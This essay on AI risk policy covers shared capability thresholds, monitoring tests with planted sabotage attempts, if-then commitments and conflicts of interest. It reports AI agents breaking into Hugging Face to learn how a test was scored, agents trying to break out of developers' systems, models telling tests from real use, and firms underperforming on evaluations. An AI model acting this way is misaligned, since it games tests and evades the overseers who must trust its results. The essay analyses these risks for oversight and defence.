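If these are natural logarithms, 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and 0.76 means about 47%. According to Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026), Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68. He doesn't say in his essay where the first limit should be or when it would start. Infobae found no public reply from other labs by the next day.

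A shared threshold would help in the assurance game because each firm would know what the others had promised and evaluators would have something specific to check. It would help less in the prisoner's dilemma unless breaking the promise carried a penalty. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Altman sees the proposal as a way to further the White House Accord's goals. Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult, so they may need the government's help to make such an agreement.

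Perplexity is a promising but incomplete measure. Labs use different training data and divide text into tokens differently, so their scores are hard to compare. Step-by-step reasoning also makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a firm could stop at the perplexity limit and keep racing by improving its models' reasoning.

A limit would also give a firm near the threshold a reason to make its model look worse on tests, whereas companies usually want their models to look good. Outside evaluators would therefore have to run the test themselves on text that the firm had not seen, and check that the firm had given them its best model.

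Publishing the scores has its own risk. Pachocki acknowledges that they give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and in *Racing to the Precipice* this kind of information makes the race more dangerous. It would be safer for firms to give their exact scores to an evaluator, who would tell the others only whether each firm was still below the agreed level of capability.

How the limit ends also matters. While the leader waits at the threshold, its rivals can catch up. If everyone may then proceed on the same day, Δ is close to zero and the leader can do almost no safety work without falling behind. A better rule would let each firm continue only after an evaluator had approved that firm's monitoring, so that a firm could gain a lead by doing the safety work first.

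## Writing the analysis for each decision maker and checking whether it is used

An analyst should build one model and write a short document from it for each decision maker. A firm deciding whether to pause wants to know what a delay would cost it, while a government deciding how large a fine to set wants to know how much a law would reduce the harm to everyone outside the firm.

### Four documents from one finding

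In this invented example, a developer plants sabotage attempts in its own systems and finds that its monitoring misses 20% of them. Six more weeks of work would cut that to 5%, but delaying the next training run that long would cost $1 billion. The analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that agents in the run will seriously try to break out of the developer's systems. The chance of an undetected breakout is then 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% if the run starts now and 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% if the developer waits.

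A breakout would cost the company $100 billion. An investor is considering paying $10 billion for 1% of the company, and four other developers are in the same position as this one.

| Document | Question | Unit of loss | Length | Evidence the reader expects | Recommended choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board paper | Start the run now or wait? | The company's value | Four pages | Internal test results, cost of delay | Wait six weeks |
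| Funder's conditions | Invest on the current terms or add a condition? | The value of the stake | One page of terms, two of reasons | A test that the company doesn't control | Add the condition |
| Legislator's brief | Should the law require a monitoring test before large runs? | Harm to the public, measured by the chance of a breakout | Two pages | Results from several developers, costs, objections | Require the test |
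| Evaluator's test plan | How many attempts to plant, and what counts as a pass? | A wrong verdict | Ten pages or more | Past tests, details of the monitoring | Plant 60 and allow six misses |

The lengths are rules of thumb. Each document should open with its key sentence:

- Board paper: "Waiting six weeks would cost us $1 billion and save about $1.5 billion in expected losses, so we should wait."
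- Funder's conditions: "We will pay the $10 billion once an outside evaluator confirms that the company's monitoring has passed the test."
- Legislator's brief: "If all five developers had to pass a monitoring test before their next large run, the chance of at least one breakout would fall from about 10% to 2.5%, at a cost to them of about $5 billion."
- Evaluator's test plan: "Plant 60 sabotage attempts, and pass the monitoring if it misses no more than six."

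The investor's figures are the board's divided by 100. The investor's stake gains $15 million from the lower risk and loses $10 million from the delay, which leaves up to $5 million to pay for the test. The legislator's figures are based on the assumption that breakouts at the five developers are independent.

With 60 attempts, monitoring with a true miss rate of 20% would pass only about 3% of the time, and monitoring with a true miss rate of 5% would fail about 3% of the time. With 20 attempts and a limit of two misses, monitoring with the 20% rate would pass 21% of the time. Even the 60-attempt test would pass monitoring with a 10% rate about three times in five, and the evaluator should tell the other readers this.

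After the key sentence, the reader needs the assumption that is most likely to reverse its conclusion if wrong. For the board, this is the assumption that there is a 10% chance that agents try to break out. If the chance is below about 6.7%, waiting costs more than it saves.

The same facts can also lead to opposite recommendations. If a breakout would cost the company only $50 billion, waiting would save it $0.75 billion and the board should start the run. The case for the law would stay the same, because the harm to the public would not change. The analyst should tell the legislator about the board's position, since the company's good commercial reason to start the run is a strong argument for a law.

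### How officials respond to evidence

Some of the best evidence that research can change policy comes from *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), a study of 1,818 mayors at a 2016 convention in Brazil. The researchers randomly chose 881 of them and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A local presenter explained the research, showed an example letter and handed out a printed summary. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Interviewers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. In the control group, 32% were using reminders, and attending the session raised the likelihood of using them by about 10 percentage points.

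That estimate has a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 21 points. It is also the effect on mayors who attended. Most of those invited did not, so every 100 invitations led to only about four more municipalities using reminders. Hjort and colleagues cannot rule out that some mayors simply learned that the letters existed, or that a bare recommendation would have worked as well.

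In a separate experiment, 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores. They could then give up lottery tickets for a trip to the United States to learn the result of a real study. On average, they were willing to give up tickets that Hjort and colleagues valued at about $36. Studies with larger samples changed the officials' estimates more, but about a quarter did not change their estimates at all.

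Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, found more bias. They surveyed 400 people who work on international development, of whom 21% were policymakers and the rest aid agency staff or researchers. Each person assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment, then saw invented results, randomly better or worse than their own estimate, and revised their probabilities.

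People changed their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad news. They also seemed to pay too little attention to confidence intervals, which show how precise a result is, though this finding was less consistent. Vivalt and Coville calculate that after six studies, a typical respondent would think a programme about 9% more effective than an ideal reasoner with the same starting beliefs would, and the respondent's range of likely effects would be 31% too narrow. People took better account of precision when they saw sample sizes instead of confidence intervals.

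Hjort and colleagues found no preference for good news, although their estimate for large studies was imprecise. An analyst should guard against the bias but not assume that every official has it.

An analyst writing about ASI should expect a smaller effect than the one in Brazil. Reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, several trials had already tested them, and a mayor could adopt them without anyone else's vote. Measures against ASI risk are harder to adopt because nobody can run a trial of ASI containment, a delay can cost a billion dollars, and a law needs hundreds of votes.

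The methods of presentation probably transfer better. The analyst should talk to the person who decides and bring a draft they can use, such as a contract clause or the text of a bill. A count, such as "the monitoring missed 12 of 60 planted attempts", is easier to weigh than an interval, such as "20%, with a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 32%". Because an official may give good news too much weight, a report on a successful containment test should put the failed tests beside it.

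### Describing a near miss

The description of an incident can also change what people do about it. *Near‐Misses and Future Disaster Preparedness* (Dillon, Tinsley and Burns, 2014) found that people who interpreted a near miss as a disaster that did not occur thought the system was resilient, underestimated later dangers and took more risks. Interpreting it as a disaster that almost happened made the system seem vulnerable and encouraged precautions. Barrett and Baum cite this finding as a reason to analyse ASI risk formally instead of relying on impressions.

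In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) asked people how they would respond to a hurricane. Those who had read about an earlier near miss that did no damage were less likely to protect themselves than those who had read about no near miss or about one with obvious harm. Reading about the harmless near miss seems to have made people more optimistic.

Expertise may not do much to protect people from the sense of security that near misses can produce. *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2011) reports this effect in professional risk experts as well as the general public. In *Close encounters*, Dillon says that researchers still need to study whose view prevails when members of a group, such as a board or committee, have different experiences of near misses and decide together.

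An analyst could truthfully describe the Hugging Face attack in a calm or an alarming way. In the calmer version, OpenAI's agents broke into one company to learn how a test was scored, and OpenAI then contained them. In the more alarming version, about 700 agents joined an attack, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that they were its own. The calmer version leaves out the role of luck, since the agents' narrow aim probably limited the damage. But the attack fell far short of loss of control, so it would be wrong to call it a near miss for human extinction. An honest analyst should explain which safeguards worked, what was luck and what a more capable model might have done with the same access.

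*Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* reports a field study and two laboratory studies in which people's sense of risk declined as time passed after a failed attack. Wiblin expects that after another shocking AI incident, the typical legislator in the debate will know less about AI and the public will want a simple explanation of any new law. He recommends drafting the laws now, while people have time to think. The two-page brief should also be drafted now, for the same reason.

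### Recommending action before the evidence is complete

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Their report makes no specific policy recommendations, but in a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, lists "if-then" safety commitments among the practical ways to reduce serious failures.

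An if-then commitment is a promise to take a particular action if somebody observes a particular thing. It lets people who disagree about today's risk agree on what would change their minds. An executive who is sure that the monitoring works gives up little by promising to wait if it fails a test. In the invented case, an analyst could recommend:

| If | Then | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
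| The monitoring misses more than six of 60 planted attempts | Wait six weeks and test again | The board | Before the run starts |
| An agent reaches the internet without permission | Stop the run and tell the government | The head of incident response | Within 24 hours |
| Nobody has a valid test result by the deadline | Treat the test as failed | The board | The same day |

The rule about internet access would have applied at OpenAI in late May 2026, when one of its teams noticed forbidden access weeks before the attack. Without the rule about missing results, which is easy to forget, a company could avoid a delay by never finishing the test.

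Conditional recommendations fail if nobody observes the trigger in time. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability could stay hidden until after release. A model could also improve enough between two tests to pass the threshold unnoticed. And a company can rewrite a promise before it has to keep it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

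Analysts can reduce these problems by setting triggers well below the dangerous level and by getting the promise into a contract or a law. But if the harm could become irreversible before anyone notices that a trigger has been reached, a conditional recommendation is not enough, and the analyst has to argue for acting now.

### What to withhold

A report on weak safeguards can help someone exploit them. An analyst should not publish unfixed security flaws, details of the defences around a model's weights, or prompts that get past a safety filter. The evaluator should also keep the planted sabotage attempts secret, because a developer that knew about them could prepare for them.

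For each sensitive detail, the analyst can ask whether it would help an attacker and whether it would change the decision maker's choice. The board needs to know that the monitoring missed 12 of 60 attempts, but only the security team needs to know how those 12 got through. A detail that would both help an attacker and change the decision maker's choice belongs in a confidential annex.

The best time to arrange the confidential channel is before finding anything sensitive. In December 2011 a US advisory board recommended that two research teams leave key methods out of papers on how H5N1 bird flu could spread between ferrets. Officials then struggled to find a practical way to share the methods only with people who needed them. In March 2012 the board approved revised versions of both papers for full publication, though it split 12 to 6 on one of them.

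Different readers can receive different amounts of detail, but every version should have the same finding, probabilities and main assumptions. The public version should also say what kind of material is missing and whether it would change the conclusion. For example, it could say, "We have left out how 12 attempts evaded the monitoring. The details do not affect our estimate." The analyst can check for consistency by imagining that each reader sees all the other versions. If any reader would feel misled, the analyst has done more than withhold detail.

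US rules generally stop a listed company from giving important unpublished information to selected investors unless they agree to keep it confidential, and investors who agree may then be unable to trade the shares. An analyst who has seen a listed developer's failed test should therefore take legal advice before telling a fund about it.

Secrecy can also protect a developer from embarrassment. Software security researchers often deal with this by giving a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. That works for a flaw in one company's server, but less well for a weakness that every frontier model shares and nobody knows how to fix. In that case, the analyst may have to publish that the weakness exists and keep how to exploit it secret indefinitely.

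### Conflicts of interest

Developers write much of the analysis that governments read, partly because they have most of the evidence. Anthropic is promoting a federal bill, OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal framework, and staff of both companies helped write Chan and colleagues' assessment of automated AI research. Bengio and colleagues list Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among their report's reviewers, though the writers had full discretion over its content.

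Critics say the rules AI developers propose would protect those developers from competition. Altman suggested licensing powerful AI models when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023. That October, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, accused some large technology companies of spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. The economic argument is sound. A law that costs every developer $10 million a year would take 0.02% of revenue from a company with $50 billion in sales and 10% from one with $100 million.

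The developers can fairly reply that a law can spare small companies its heaviest duties, as California's SB 53 does. Some proposals, such as a compulsory wait before using a new model for research, would also burden the leading companies most. But this reply doesn't work for a licence that every developer needs, however small. And even if a company exaggerates a danger for profit, the danger can still be real. Hinton and Bengio, for example, are worried about it, though neither runs a frontier AI company.

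A less obvious problem is what developers leave out. They choose which tests to publish, and they are unlikely to propose the measures that would cost them most. Four safeguards would help:

- Disclose who paid for the analysis, who supplied the data and who could edit the text, as METR did for its Hugging Face investigation.
- List which companies would gain or lose from each option.
- Ask a smaller competitor and an independent researcher to review the draft, and publish their objections.
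- Check whether the recommendation depends on a number that only the developer can supply.

In the invented case, the board paper fails the last check. If the company had estimated the cost of delay at $2 billion instead of $1 billion, the analyst would have recommended starting the run, so an outsider should examine that figure first.

Legislators can also demand the evidence behind a claim. OpenAI says it has evidence that looped transformers, models that reuse the same layers several times, are not much harder to monitor. Wiblin wants Congress to ask about every experiment the company ran on this. He would also ask Anthropic for its evidence on whether pressing ahead with recursive self-improvement is safe.

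Analysts have conflicts of interest too. An analyst funded by donors worried about extinction has a reason to find a high risk, and one who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to find a low one. Analysts should disclose these interests as well.

### Checking whether anyone used it

Before delivering the analysis, the analyst should write down what the decision maker would choose today and what finding would change their mind, because people easily forget what they used to think. After the decision, the analyst can add what happened:

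> On 15 January 2027, the board decided whether to start the training run or wait. Before the analysis, its choice was to start. After the analysis, it chose to wait six weeks because the monitoring had missed 12 of 60 planted attempts. The next review is on 26 February.

Without the earlier answer, the analyst might take credit for something that would have happened anyway. In Brazil, 32% of the control group used tax reminders. If the researchers had looked only at the mayors who attended the session, they would have found that about 42% later used reminders and credited the session with roughly four times its real effect.

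An analysis can be useful without changing the choice. If the monitoring had missed only two attempts and the board had started the run as planned, the record would show that the board had been ready to wait. The following are signs of failure:

- A minister cites the report in a speech, but nobody can name a choice that it affected.
- Readers remember the probability of catastrophe and forget the options.
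- The report arrives after the decision.
- An official quotes only the parts that support an existing plan.
- The board accepts the recommendation but gives nobody the money or a deadline to carry it out.
- A trigger occurs and nobody acts.

A citation may still do some good, because research can gradually change how officials think, as Hjort and colleagues point out. But an analyst cannot tell this influence from none, and should not count it as success. It is better to look for specific changes. For instance, an analyst who sends the US task force a draft rule on incident reporting can compare it with the recommendations due in February. If nothing in them resembles the draft, the analyst can ask the task force's staff why, and then decide whether to revise the draft or take it to Congress.
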